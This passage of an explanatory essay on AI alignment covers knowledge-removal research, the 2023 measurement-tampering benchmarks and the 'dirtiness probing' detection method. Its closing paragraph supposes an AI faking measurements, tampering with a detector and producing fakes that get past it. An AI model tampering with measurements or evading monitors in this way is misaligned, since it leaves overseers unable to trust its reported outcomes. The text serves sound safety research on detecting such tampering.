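Igor Shilov and colleagues used a later version of the idea to remove knowledge from language models in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They confined what a model learned about biology to certain connections, then deleted those connections. Relearning the biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common method that tries to suppress knowledge a model already has. The model had apparently stored the knowledge in the intended connections, even though some of the training data was mislabeled.

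These results weaken information inaccessibility as an obstacle for engineers, who don't need to guess where a network will store "diamond" if training can put it in a chosen place. This possibility led Turner to raise his estimate of what genes might do. But people still have to label the examples. If they can't recognise a good fake, their labels will send fakes and diamonds to the same region, and a goal attached to that region will cover both. This problem didn't arise in the grid world because its diamond and ghost were different by definition.

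Researchers have also studied whether a network's internal states distinguish a real outcome from a faked measurement of it, as with the diamond in the vault. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides four text datasets for testing this. In one, a detector must determine whether a program works or only passes its tests. Each example has several measurements. In the trusted examples, nobody has tampered with the measurements, so the outcome is real if all of them are positive. In the untrusted examples, positive measurements may be real or fake, and the detector must distinguish them without training on any labelled fakes.

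In one technique, *dirtiness probing*, the researchers train a simple classifier, or probe, on the network's internal states to tell trusted positive examples from untrusted positive ones. The untrusted set also includes real successes, so the probe can't separate the two sets perfectly. But fakes may produce more unusual internal states than real successes do. If so, the probe will give them a higher probability of coming from the untrusted set. The researchers leave out examples with any negative measurement, because these are unusual for reasons unrelated to tampering.

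Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probe gives a 55% chance that one success came from the untrusted set and a 95% chance for another. The vault's owner would investigate the second. This works only if fake successes produce more unusual activity inside the network than real ones do, and a rare but real success could look just as unusual. The best techniques in the study beat simpler ones on most of the four sets but left considerable room for improvement.

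Even a very good detector would only show whether the diamond was still in the vault. People who love a dog want it to be well, not just to know how it is. Designers might try to give an AI such a motive by rewarding it whenever the detector reported a real diamond. But the detector would then be one more measurement the AI could tamper with, and training would favour any fake that looked ordinary enough to get past it.
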